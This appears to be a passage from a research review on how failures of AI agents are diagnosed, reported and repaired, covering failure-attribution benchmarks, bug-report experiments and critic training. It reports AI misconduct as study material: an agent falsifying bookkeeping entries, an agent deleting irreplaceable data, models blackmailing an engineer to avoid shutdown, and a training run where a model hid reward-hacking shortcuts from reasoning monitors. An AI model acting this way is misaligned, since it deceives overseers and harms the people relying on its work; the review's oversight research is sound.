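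Adding more models' opinions does not easily make a diagnosis accurate. In *Who Broke the System?*, Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026) had several differently prompted models review a first model's diagnosis and vote, with each vote weighted by the model's stated confidence. The vote alone was still not accurate, and the researchers had to use the reviews to train the first model further.

A simpler improvement is to record more. Who&When records what the agents wrote but not the instructions and messages they received. Chen, Wang and colleagues judged that this omission would prevent developers from reliably finding the cause in at least 21% of its cases. On their own benchmark, one method's step-level accuracy rose from 17% to 30% when it was given the agents' inputs and the system's configuration. This is a strong reason to include the agent's instructions and tool descriptions in a report,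 even if the log already seems complete.

### Testing a cause by rerunning

All of these methods guess what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. DoVer tests the guess by changing a step and running the agents again. It automates the kind of rewinding and editing that developers did by hand with AGDebugger, and it has four stages:

1. It splits the log into attempts, starting a new one wherever the agents made a new plan.
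2. For each attempt, a model proposes a faulty step and a reason.
3. The model turns this into an edit to the plan or to an instruction that the coordinating agent gave to another agent.
4. The system restores the run to that point, applies the edit and lets the agents continue. It does this three times.

DoVer counts a suspected cause as validated if at least two of the three runs succeed, and as refuted if the agents carried out the edit but made no real progress. In one refuted case, the model attributed the failure to a web-browsing agent not opening a data file. The agent had opened the file, and telling it to do so again changed nothing. An overseer that only read the log would have reported this incorrect diagnosis.

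Ma, Zhang and colleagues tested 234 suspected causes of failure on web and file tasks. The reruns validated 49, partly validated 16 and refuted 46, so about four in ten of the diagnoses with a conclusive result were wrong. The other 123 were inconclusive, often because the agents did not or could not carry out the edit.

Between 18% and 28% of the edited runs succeeded, depending on the task set, and 49% did so in a separate test on maths problems. Two methods in which the system criticised its own final answer and tried to improve it fixed none of 26 failed cases. But neither method is a plain retry from the same point, and agents sometimes succeed on a second attempt by luck. If an unedited rerun would have succeeded 30% of the time, the chance of at least two successes in three would be 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ ≈ 0.22, so DoVer would validate about 22% of irrelevant edits. With a 10% chance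 of success, it would validate about 3%.

The remedy is to also rerun without the edit. For example, the bookkeeping engineer's ten replays with a "needs review" status need ten more without it. If the agent behaved honestly in nine of the first ten and three of the second, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in fifty. Xia and colleagues point out that reruns can give unstable results because changing one step changes every later message and tool result, which is mainly a reason to do more reruns.

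A successful rerun shows that an edit was enough to save the run, but not that the original step was the only cause or even wrong, since a good hint can rescue an agent at many points. Ma, Zhang and colleagues often found several edits that each repaired the same failure. They concluded that asking for the single faulty step is often the wrong question, and that a debugging method should be judged by whether the failure goes away. That standard seems right for someone who needs a fix.

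Reruns only slightly improve agreement with expert labels. In TraceElephant, they raised step-level accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about seven more cases out of 220.

The researchers read some of the inconclusive reruns and found that the web-browsing agent could not jump to the bottom of a page or read PDFs properly. After they added a scrolling tool and improved the handling of PDFs, DoVer could solve three of the inconclusive cases. Unlike the edits to instructions, which had each rescued a single run, these changes would help with every later task of the same kind.

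### From diagnosis to repair

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference*, tried to make lasting repairs automatically. They used 443 failures from workflows built on three commercial platforms, where users connect ready-made parts such as a model call, a search or a piece of code. Their tool, FlowFixer, writes checks for each part, picks the part most likely to be at fault, and assigns the failure one of sixteen causes. Each cause has a repair strategy, such as stricter instructions for a badly written prompt. FlowFixer then edits the workflow, discards edits that look faulty, and runs the rest on the original input. If the run fails, it uses the result to try again, up to a limit.

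FlowFixer repaired 71.3% of the workflows, compared with 43.7% to 59.4% for six other repair tools. Without the list of causes, it found the faulty part almost as often (80.2% of cases, against 84.4%). But when it found the right part, it identified the right cause only 54.4% of the time, against 87.9% with the list. Its repair rate also fell to 53.5%. Knowing why a part failed therefore seems to matter a good deal, beyond knowing which part failed. This is some of the best evidence that a report should include a cause as well as a location.

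A repair can work without a correct diagnosis. The version without the list got both the part and the cause right in about 0.802 × 0.544 ≈ 44% of cases but repaired 53.5%, so in at least roughly one case in ten it repaired the workflow despite a wrong diagnosis. Learning from failed attempts also contributed to repairs. When FlowFixer could not do this, its repair rate dropped to 54.2%, about as low as without the list of causes.

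How much diagnosis adds over retrying is still unknown, because none of the six tools compared with FlowFixer simply reruns the unchanged workflow. If an unchanged workflow succeeded 30% of the time, three attempts would produce at least one success in 66% of cases, not far below FlowFixer's rate. A successful retry may be all the user needs that day, but the workflow would still fail 70% of the time afterwards. A fair comparison would give both approaches the same number of attempts and then run each final workflow many times on new inputs. FlowFixer accepts a repair once it works on the original input, which doesn't test whether it works on new ones. Gains can shrink a lot on new cases, as they did with the finance agent's instructions.

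### Misconduct and causes outside the log

Most of these benchmarks contain tasks that the agent failed, not necessarily ones in which it misbehaved. If the only check on the bookkeeping agent is whether the month is closed, its run counts as a success, so Z(τ) is 0 and the run has no decisive error by definition. To apply the definition to misconduct, an overseer has to count the misconduct itself as a failure, as the five-step example did with any false entry.

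Rahman and colleagues searched 2,518 runs for unsafe actions, including runs that had passed their tests, and found 65. None of these actions was necessary for the task, and 75% were irreversible. In one run that counted as solved, the agent ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment. An overseer that investigates only failed tasks would miss many of the most important findings. A simple keyword search missed 77% of the unsafe actions, and finding them required a model to read the whole run.

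Blaming one step is also often artificial. Rahman and colleagues found that about 43% of failed runs had no single turning point and the failure built up gradually. When several errors combine, *DCFA* labels the step whose correction would help most, but a report on such a run should probably list the main contributing steps.

The definition's most serious limitation for finding fixes is that it only considers changes to what the agents did. The tool that accepts "paid" without a bank reference took no action, so it can never be the decisive error, even though changing it may be the best fix. FlowFixer does better here because it can trace a failure to any part of a workflow, including its instructions and checks, and edit that part. But it can't edit the underlying model's training, and neither a log nor a rerun shows which habits that training rewarded.

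## Experiments on what a repair needs from the report

When an AI agent does the repair, researchers can change one part of a report, run the repair again and count how often it works. Few human engineers would agree to repeat a repair this way. Most of these experiments concern bugs in ordinary code, where researchers can use automatic tests to check whether a repair worked. Fewer concern repairs to a model's own behaviour, where success is much harder to judge.

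### What helps an agent fix a bug

Khatib, Mathews and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Bug Report for an AI Agent?*, recorded which of 27 features appeared in 433 bug reports from open-source projects and related these features to the results of 87 repair agents. A blog article with the same title (2026) gives the effect sizes. The agents fixed the bug in 47.7% of 37,671 results. Bruno, Giagnorio and colleagues (2026), in *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents*, similarly analyzed 441 reports from the same collection, using one agent with three models.

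| Feature of the report | Odds ratio, Khatib and colleagues | Odds ratio, Bruno and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested fix | 3.61 | 3.97 as code, 3.16 in words |
| Way to reproduce the bug | 2.52 for a script | 1.89 for any steps (not significant) |
| Location of the fault | 2.33 for the file | 1.89 to 2.75 (not significant) |
| Greater length (one standard deviation) | 0.49 | 0.64 |

The odds of a repair are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the odds ratio is the odds with a feature divided by the odds without it. For a bug that an agent would otherwise fix half the time, a ratio of 3.61 corresponds to a success rate of 78%, 2.52 to 72% and 2.33 to 70%. The ratio of 0.49 for a longer report corresponds to 33%.

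The two studies agree more about location than the labels suggest. Their ratios are similar, but Bruno and colleagues' estimates are less certain because they tested far fewer agents. The studies used largely the same bugs, so neither independently confirms the other. A bug that comes with a suggested fix may also be easier, because someone has already worked out what to do about it. Bruno and colleagues adjusted for each bug's estimated difficulty and the size of the developers' own repair, which only partly addresses this problem.

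They therefore ran an experiment on 65 reports that contained every main type of information, removing one type at a time. Without the suggested fix, the odds of success fell by 35%. Removing only the location made no clear difference, but removing both the location and the suggested fix cut the odds by 58%. The agents then needed more steps, and the average cost of an attempt rose by 3% to 39%, depending on the model.

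The value of a suggestion depended on how complete it was. Two of the researchers compared 114 suggested fixes with the developers' actual repairs. They judged 68 complete, 29 partial, 13 to be alternative solutions and 4 misleading. Removing a complete suggestion reduced success by 11%, while removing a partial one changed nothing. Much of the benefit therefore comes from reporters who had already solved the problem, so the finding is less useful to an overseer who hasn't.

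In their own experiment, Khatib and colleagues used 283 bugs from a different collection and two openly available models, Qwen and Gemma. They altered the reports in 17 ways, and the blog article shows how much success fell for four of these changes.

| Alteration | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the requirements for the corrected code | −64.6 points | −55.4 points |
| Remove references to files | −39.5 points | −28.6 points |
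| Remove section headings | −30.4 points | −9.6 points |
| Flatten the lists | −26.6 points | −10.8 points |

The last two alterations removed no content, so Khatib and colleagues conclude that structure alone can affect success. The smaller drops are weaker evidence, however. Khatib and colleagues report 100% success with the full report, which suggests that they compared only bugs each model had already solved with it. If so, some of these successes were lucky, and the models would have done worse on a second try even with an unaltered report. This could account for most of the 10-point drops for Gemma, but the drops of 40 points or more are too large to explain this way.

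### Writing for an agent and for a person

Developers in surveys usually say steps to reproduce the bug are among the most useful things in a report. But agents in the study by Khatib and colleagues gained little from steps written in prose and did better when the report included a script they could run. Readable descriptions did not help, and agents succeeded slightly more often when the prose was more complex, perhaps because precise technical descriptions score as hard to read.

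The bigger difference may be in how people and models respond when a report is missing something. A person can ask the reporter. In the experiment, Qwen searched more widely and sometimes used up its 50 turns without producing a repair, while Gemma settled early on a plausible interpretation and wrote code for it. An overseer would notice at once that Qwen had produced no repair, but might accept Gemma's wrong repair as finished.

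If a coding agent were to repair the bookkeeping tool, the engineer's report should name the file that handles the status field and replace the request to replay the run with a script that does so. It should also specify that the corrected tool must reject "paid" without a bank reference, accept "needs review", and still process matched invoices. The report should keep the sentence about the clerk for the engineer who supervises the agent, although the agent itself doesn't need it.

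Bruno and colleagues found that reports that linked to other pages had about half the odds of success. They think this is probably because such bugs are harder, with the relevant facts scattered, rather than because links do harm. Still, a note that only points to a shared record of the evidence may not be enough for an agent, so the sender should copy the essential facts into the note.

Real reports are often much less detailed than those in the test collections. *The 6.4pp Tax* (2026) describes RealSWE, a study in which seven models attempted the same tasks from both the original descriptions and the casual, sparse requests that developers tend to write. The models completed fewer tasks from the sparse requests.

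AI tools can fill the gaps, but their additions need checking. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026) found that open-source maintainers rejected 23.53% of AI-generated scripts or steps for reproducing a bug, compared with 5.14% of other scripts or steps. They also challenged technical claims more often when AI had generated them. Even so, reports in which AI had helped to reproduce or diagnose the bug were more likely to be valid. The study recommends disclosing the use of AI and naming a person who will answer questions, rerun the tests and update the report. Running the scripts before sending them would presumably have caught many of those that were rejected.

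### The cost of a wrong suggestion

*XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether wrong suggestions harm an agent's work by adding plausible but false advice to tasks from six existing tests. A model that could see the correct solution wrote most of the false suggestions. They took the form "I think the issue is in...", which left the agent free to disagree.

With the false advice, Claude Opus 4.8's success rate on the collection of bugs used by Bruno and colleagues fell from 90.0% to 75.5%. The other four models lost between about 7 and 17 points. The worst drop was on a test of command-line tasks, where Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 67.4% to 36.0%. One model did slightly better with the false advice on one coding test, perhaps because it explored more. Warning agents about misleading suggestions helped only partly.

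These figures give a rough idea of how accurate a suggestion has to be. Let p be the probability that it is right, g the gain in success if it is right and h the loss if it is wrong. The suggestion helps on average when

p × g > (1 − p) × h, or p > h / (g + h)

If Bruno and colleagues' 11% means percentage points, we can take g to be 11 points. If h is between 7 and 17 points, the suggestion has to be right roughly 40 to 60% of the time. This is only a rough estimate because the two studies used different agents and models, and newer models may be better at resisting bad advice.

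Human reporters easily meet this standard (only 4 of their 114 suggestions were misleading), but an automated overseer may not. On the harder tests of failure attribution, the best methods named the exact step in only about a third of cases, although naming a nearby step can still lead to the right fix. Cautious wording gives little protection against false suggestions, because those in XYEval were worded as opinions. An overseer that has not tested its diagnosis might do better to report the location and the required behaviour without suggesting a fix.

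### Critiques with one flaw at a time

An accurate critique can still be incomplete, or identify a problem without offering a solution. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared these flaws directly. A model drafted a detailed description of a video, a trained expert wrote a critique with corrections, and the model used the critique to revise the description. The researchers collected about 20,000 sets of draft, critique and revision, and used most of them to train another model.

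They then had Gemini 2.5 Pro add one type of flaw at a time to the critiques. If an expert wrote that a man was wearing black, not white, the inaccurate version might say blue, not white, and the non-constructive version might say only that he was not wearing white. To make a critique incomplete, Gemini removed a necessary correction. The table shows how well the model performed after training with each set of critiques. The caption and critique scores measure, from 0 to 100, how closely the model's wording matched the experts'.

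| Critiques used in training | Writing captions | Picking the better caption | Writing critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' critiques after a second check | 18.2 | 89.8% | 41.7 |
| Experts' critiques before the second check | 14.8 | 73.1% | 35.7 |
| Not constructive | 13.4 | 67.2% | 32.9 |
| Incomplete | 12.5 | 56.6% | 28.7 |
| Inaccurate | 12.1 | 47.1% | 21.9 |
| Written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, with access to the video | 12.7 | 62.0% | 26.2 |

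Guessing would pick the better caption half the time, so the model trained on inaccurate critiques had learned nothing useful about which was better. Leaving out the fix did the least damage of the three flaws, but the damage was still considerable. This agrees with the weaker evidence from hospitals that suggesting actions helps. An overseer rewarded only for spotting errors would have no reason to suggest any.

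The ranking of the three flaws is not very reliable, because it depends on how much of each critique Gemini changed. The last column also exaggerates the effect of leaving out the fix. It compares the model's critiques with expert critiques that include a fix, so a model that never learned to suggest fixes was bound to score lower.

Cen and colleagues measured what a model learned from thousands of critiques, not whether a single critique led to a repair. Their results are therefore more relevant to a training team with a large archive of findings than to an engineer with one report. For such an archive, the second check looks well worth the effort. The experts had passed six rounds of exams and completed a month of training, yet having someone else correct their work raised the model's accuracy at picking the better caption from 73.1% to 89.8%.

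### Repairs to a model's behaviour

Chen and colleagues, who followed the 255 bug reports from agent projects, recommend that a report record the symptom, the model's behaviour that exposed it, and the evidence for repairing the harness, the model or both. If the evidence supports repairing the model, developers then need a way to tell whether retraining has worked. No existing test suite covers a habit such as falsifying records when a tool blocks completion.

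Good tests do exist for some habits. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AI systems that try to repair other models by proposing training methods and data, then using test scores to improve them. They worked on ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules). These failures were "well-characterized" in that public benchmarks already measured them, so the automated researchers could compare two methods without anyone having to judge which looked better.

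The automated researchers found methods that reduced all ten failures without making the models less capable. Anthropic says the best methods also worked on benchmarks withheld from the search, in simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For deception, the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%. A model that began at 60 out of 100 would therefore reach 94 instead of 68. The automated researchers reached their figure through repeated testing, so the comparison is not quite fair if the human researchers had fewer chances to revise their ideas.

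The automated researchers worked mainly from a set of tests. A good test may therefore be more useful to a training team than a suggested fix, and the report on the bookkeeping agent already contains the start of a test. In 40 tasks with unpaid invoices, the model falsified an entry in 14 runs. But 40 tasks are too few to judge a repair, because a drop from 14 runs to 7 could plausibly be chance. The team would need about 100 runs before the repair and 100 after to have an 80% chance of detecting that the rate had halved.

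A repair can also pass the test it was built for and fail elsewhere. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied older Claude models that sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on similar dilemmas with good responses improved scores on the test but not on separate audits of the model's behaviour.

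The content of the training examples made a large difference. According to *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, a summary of the work, training on good responses alone reduced blackmail from 22% to 15%, while training on responses that included the ethical reasoning behind them reduced it to 3%. Another set of examples was quite unlike the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. This set worked as well as one 28 times larger that imitated the test, and the improvement carried over better to other situations.

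After finding 14 falsified ledgers, an overseer would probably first suggest training the model on more cases like them. These results suggest that this remedy is also the most likely to appear to work when it hasn't. The model might learn to leave unmatched invoices open but still alter stock counts. A proposed change to training therefore needs a held-out test. The test should go beyond another 40 invoices and include tasks that resemble the original only in giving the model a reason to falsify something.

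### When the evidence disappears instead of the problem

The test also has to use evidence that the repair could not have altered directly. *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published by Google in October 2026, describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model could avoid the penalty by leaving shortcuts out of its reasoning, even if it still took them.

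*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results. During training, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with cheating became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have reported a great improvement. If the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the unmentioned ones would have risen roughly fourfold, from about 11 to 46.

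In a comparable run without the penalty, mentions of cheating stayed about constant, which is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused their decline. The evidence that it caused the additional shortcuts is weaker, since models can also discover more of them as ordinary training goes on. This was one small run, so the exact percentages may not apply to other models.

The same could happen to the bookkeeping agent's reasoning just after step 84. If the training team penalised the model for writing that the payments were missing, later runs might contain the same false entries with an innocent explanation. The overseer should therefore ask the team not to train against the reasoning quoted in the report, and the test should count "paid" invoices with no payment in the bank record. This count would fall only if the model stopped making false entries or stopped handling the invoices, so the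 test also needs ledgers the model can complete honestly.

### Choosing between remedies

An overseer will often think of several remedies and have to recommend one. There is little direct evidence on how well models make this choice. The closest is from August 2026, when Baig, Joren and Benton tested in *TASTE* whether models could judge proposals for AI safety research. They showed models 92 pairs of proposals and asked which one experienced researchers had preferred. The best model agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for a human expert.

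With only 92 pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing, since the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 70%.

The benchmark is a limited guide to choosing fixes because it measures agreement with researchers' preferences, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked. Anthropic says the team looked for pairs on which people agreed because such hard-to-check work has no other standard. Research proposals are also vaguer than most fixes, so models might well be better at choosing between fixes such as a new permission and a new instruction.

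Where a good test exists, the team can try several remedies and compare the results, as the automated researchers did, instead of relying on anyone's choice. But a remedy can come out best by luck. Suppose the training team tries 20 changes that do nothing, testing each on 40 bookkeeping tasks with a true failure rate of 35%. The average result will be 14 failures, but the best of the 20 will typically show only 8 or 9, which the team could easily mistake for a real repair. Testing the winning change once on a fresh set of tasks would reveal the mistake.

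Neither method is reliable where no good test exists. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated safety research could convince people that a dangerous model is safe, even if the AI systems doing the research are not trying to deceive anyone. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but the evidence from TASTE gives it some support. When nobody can yet measure a finding, the most useful recommendation may be to build a test before choosing a remedy. Restricting what the agent may do can limit the harm in the meantime.

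### When the recipient is a team of agents

A team of agents may notice a problem without any of its members dealing with it. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) compared teams of cooperative agents with a single agent built on the same model, in settings where the teams were known to behave differently on safety. On software and consulting tasks, agents in teams checked less and more often ignored problems or passed them on. The paper attributes much of the safety gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent leaves the safety of the whole system to the others.

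More discussion, whether in group chats or through mutual criticism, did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to name one agent as safety lead for the whole system and have a coordinating agent write a safety specification for the team. Teams with both behaved much more like a single agent.

In bug-report terms, the safety lead is the recipient for each problem and the specification states the required behaviour. Naming a lead might have helped the OpenAI agents that thought they had nobody to tell about the Hugging Face break-in, but a lead chosen from the same group could have joined the attack, as most of the others did. The study is also about how teams handle problems during their work. A safety lead could stop the bookkeeping agent from closing March with false entries, but would still have to report the finding to someone who can change the tool or the training.

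When agents belong to different people, nobody may be able to appoint a lead. *Worse Together* (2026) makes this point about systems that arise on their own, such as computing clusters and the queues through which programmers add changes to shared code. It studied groups in which each user had a separate agent and all the agents used shared resources. A report about such a group could go to whoever runs the shared resource. For example, the operator of a code queue cannot retrain anyone's agent but can limit how many changes each one submits.

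## Training models to write reports that lead to fixes

The experiments with repair agents suggest that a developer could train a model to write reports by giving each report to a repair agent and rewarding the model if the repair works. The first critics' job, by contrast, was to help people notice flaws.

### From noticing flaws to fixing them

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained OpenAI models to imitate human-written critiques of summaries. Labellers who saw the models' critiques found about 50% more flaws than those who worked alone. The researchers also had models revise their own summaries. Larger models revised better with a critique than without one, provided the system sampled several critiques and kept a good one. Small models did not improve their summaries. The researchers used revision only as a test and did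 not reward the models for critiques that led to better summaries.

Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) introduced CriticGPT, a model trained to review code. To create code with known flaws, contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had just found it. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the same program. A reward model learned to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

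On code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. But the models also reported bugs that did not exist, and longer critiques tended to include more real bugs and more nonexistent ones. Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

A reward based on ratings teaches a critic to write what raters like. That is reasonable if the critique is meant to help a person judge an answer, but less suitable if someone has to fix the answer. Raters can like a thorough critique that gives that person little idea of what to change.

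### Rewarding the revision

Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, made the revision itself the source of the reward. In their method, RCO, a critic comments on an actor's answer, the actor writes several revisions, and a judge model compares each revision with the original. The critique's reward is its critique utility:

CU(c) = (1/M) × [PS(y₁, y₀) + … + PS(y_M, y₀)]

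Here y₀ is the original answer and y₁ to y_M are the M revisions. The preference score PS is 1 if the judge prefers the revision, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it prefers the original. Yu and colleagues used five revisions per critique. If the judge preferred three revisions, called one a tie and rejected one, the critique would score 3.5/5 = 0.7.

Training then moves the critic towards a new set of probabilities:

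p*(c) = p(c) × exp(CU(c)/β) / Z

In this formula, p(c) is the probability that the untrained critic writes critique c, β limits how far training can move the critic, and Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1. With β = 0.2, for example, training multiplies the ratio between the probability of a critique that scores 0.8 and that of one that scores 0.6 by about 2.7.

The training data covered dialogue, summaries, question answering, maths and code. Each critic wrote four critiques of each of 8,000 answers, which led to 160,000 revisions. For comparison, the researchers also trained critics the older way, on a judge model's preferences between the critiques themselves. The table shows the results for a critic built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The last three columns give the percentage of correct answers.

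| Source of the critique | Critique utility × 100 | Competition maths | School maths | Short programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, original answer | – | 17.1 | 42.1 | 35.8 |
| None, actor revises unaided | 72.6 | 22.9 | 54.4 | 37.2 |
| Untrained critic | 75.8 | 25.4 | 58.1 | 39.3 |
| Critic trained on preferred critiques | 72.9 | 21.9 | 60.8 | 39.0 |
| Critic trained on revisions (RCO) | 84.3 | 32.3 | 71.0 | 41.1 |
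| Untrained critic with 70 billion parameters | 82.2 | 36.9 | 76.1 | 41.6 |

Training on preferred critiques barely helped, but training on revisions brought the small critic's performance close to that of a critic almost nine times its size. But the gain for short programs was less than two points, and programming is the task in this table most like repairing an agent's tools.

Human evaluators also compared the two kinds of trained critic on 200 answers. They preferred RCO's critiques 38% to 29.5%, with the rest ties, and the resulting revisions 47.5% to 27%. In question answering, they slightly preferred the critiques from the critic trained on preferences, but still preferred RCO's revisions. That reversal could be chance, since each task had only 40 answers. Yu and colleagues read cases and found that the critic trained on preferences often gave a fuller analysis but vaguer suggestions.

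The obvious weakness of critique utility is that the judge only has to prefer the revision. A bookkeeping agent could respond to a critique by writing a clearer final message while leaving the 17 invoices marked as paid, and the judge might well prefer the new version.

### Judgement and helpfulness

When a problem has a correct answer, a checker can replace the judge's opinion. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) did this for maths problems and found that the obvious rewards still produced poor critics.

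The critic first received a reward whenever the revised answer was correct. It became too conservative, learning to leave correct answers alone but improving little at getting wrong ones corrected. Another version of the reward gave 1 for turning a wrong answer into a correct one, 0.2 for keeping a correct answer correct, and 0 if the revision was wrong. This made the critic too aggressive, so the actor corrected more wrong answers but also spoiled more correct ones. Under each reward, the critic got better at recognising one kind of answer, correct or wrong, and worse at recognising the other.

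An overseer of AI agents could fail in the same ways. A conservative one would approve the bookkeeping run with the false entries, and an aggressive one would send the engineer looking for faults in honest runs.

Critique-RL therefore trains judgement first. In stage 1, the critic states whether the original answer is correct and earns

r₁ = 1 if the verdict is right, 0 if it is wrong

In stage 2, it earns

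r₂ = (1 if the revised answer is correct, otherwise 0) + 0.2 × r₁

minus a penalty for drifting too far from the critic that stage 1 produced. The next table shows what each part contributed on competition maths, with a model of 3 billion parameters as both actor and critic.

| Critic | Correct after revision | Verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | – |
| Trained by imitation only | 44.2% | 66.5% |
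| Stage 1 only | 45.9% | 78.7% |
| Stage 2 only | 47.6% | 79.7% |
| Both, but no reward for verdicts in stage 2 | 47.3% | 77.7% |
| Both | 48.6% | 82.8% |

Stage 1 made the critic's verdicts 12 points more accurate than imitation training had, but the actor's revisions improved by less than two points. A critic can evidently get much better at detecting errors without becoming much more useful to whoever has to correct them.

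The evidence for rewarding both abilities is stronger than the evidence for training them in separate stages or in a particular order. Stage 2 alone came within a point of the full method, which may also have had more training steps. A larger version of the model gained more, from 45.7% without a critic to 58.4% with the full method.

Critique-RL needs an answer key during training, which most agent work lacks. For bookkeeping, checking invoices marked "paid" against the bank record could replace the answer key, but someone would have to write such a check for each kind of misconduct.

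### Guidance without the answer

A critic can also step in partway through an agent's long task. *Steer, Don't Solve* (Gandhi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trained small critics to advise larger coding agents every five or ten steps. The critic checks the run so far for twelve kinds of error, such as repeating a failed command. For each error it finds, it gives the evidence and a way to recover, then adds general guidance. It is not allowed to write code or commands. After step 100 of the 150 allowed, the agent is reminded how many steps remain and urged to submit its work soon.

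The critics first learned to imitate critiques by Claude Opus 4.6. In a sample of 132 critiques, the larger model's guidance was correct and specific 67% of the time, compared with 29% for the small critic. Another 53% of the small critic's guidance pointed in the right direction but was too vague.

A second stage worked on this weakness. The small critic wrote ten critiques at each point, and a judge model picked the best and worst for correctness and clarity. Training then maximised

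log σ(β × [log(π(f⁺)/π₀(f⁺)) − log(π(f⁻)/π₀(f⁻))])

where f⁺ is the better critique and f⁻ the worse one, π is the probability that the critic now gives a critique, and π₀ is the probability it gave before this stage. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. In effect, training makes the better critique more likely relative to the worse one.

The table shows the share of 500 real software bugs that each agent fixed, alone and with a critic of 4 billion parameters.

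| Coding agent | No critic | Untrained critic | Trained critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8% | 10.2% | 14.4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 20.0% | 20.2% | 26.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.0% | 6.8% | 14.8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 21.6% | 29.8% | 35.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.4% | 16.8% | 34.8% |
| o3-mini | 19.0% | 20.4% | 28.2% |

Part of the gain has little to do with diagnosis. The trained critic raised the share of GLM-4.7-Flash's runs that ended with a submission from 36% to 79%, and a reminder about the step limit could explain much of that increase. But GPT-OSS-120B already submitted in 95% of runs and still gained 14 points. The researchers also reported the better of two critique frequencies for each agent, which slightly overstates the critics' benefit. All six agents are weak by current standards. Claude Opus 4.8 solves 90% of the same bugs unaided, so a critic would have much less room to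 help the best agents.

Gandhi and colleagues never rewarded the critics for successful fixes. They also did not filter the training critiques by whether the agent went on to succeed, because they thought success depended more on the agent. Training on judged quality worked well here but poorly in Yu and colleagues' comparison. This may be because this judge checked for two specific qualities, correct direction and clear instructions, while the other chose between whole critiques. The tasks and models differed too, so this is only a guess.

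### When the actor ignores a correct critique

An agent can also receive a correct critique and not act on it. *RIPPLE* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a coding agent to criticise its own work, giving separate credit for stopping to reflect at the right time, diagnosing the problem correctly, and making edits that follow the diagnosis and repair something. Without the credit for edits, the diagnoses were about as accurate (80.9%, against 81.5% with it), but the share of cases in which the agent's next actions followed the diagnosis fell from 74.8% to 56.8%.

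The same paper includes an unusually well-controlled test of what a critique contributes. The researchers restored the agent to the same point in a task several times and changed only the critique.

| Critique | Agent recovered | Agent broke something that had worked |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's full critique | 62.9% | 2.4% |
| None | 39.8% | 6.8% |
| Generic text of similar length and style | 42.0% | 6.1% |
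| Fluent critique pointing in the wrong direction | 25.6% | 18.9% |

Giving the full critique raised the score by 23.1 points compared with giving none. Stating only the direction kept 15.6 of those points, while giving only the evidence kept 4.9. Knowing what to do next seems to matter more to a repair agent than seeing the evidence. People may be different, since hosting companies cared a great deal about whether a security notice contained evidence. Delaying the critique by five turns lowered the score by 16.9 points, which fits Facebook's experience with the timing of bug reports.

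The training raised the agent's scores by an average of 4.8 points across four collections of programming tasks. On the collection Gandhi and colleagues used, the gain was 1.3 points and may be due to chance.

### Confessions and candour about other agents

A misbehaving agent could also write the report itself. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to add a confession after its answer when asked. In the confession, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the answer.

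A model that cheats and admits it therefore keeps the reward from cheating and gets more reward for the admission. The software developer and blogger Willison (2026) quotes four of the researchers, who compare the setup to an "anonymous tip line" where the model can turn itself in.

In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions without confessing in 4.4% of cases on average. That figure appears to be a share of all cases, so the share of violations that went unconfessed would be higher. For example, if the model had broken its instructions in 40% of cases, it would have failed to confess 11% of its violations.

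OpenAI also trained a model with a weak judge that it could fool. The model learned to exploit the judge in its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, apparently because admitting the cheating was the easiest way to score well. This is encouraging, but OpenAI calls the method a proof of concept and did the training on a small scale.

Confessions can cover what happened and what should have happened, but the method does not ask for a cause, a recipient or a fix, which a remediation-ready report also needs. According to OpenAI, most of the missed confessions occurred because the model did not realise it had done anything wrong. If the bookkeeping agent took "paid" to mean "dealt with", it would not know it had an error to confess.

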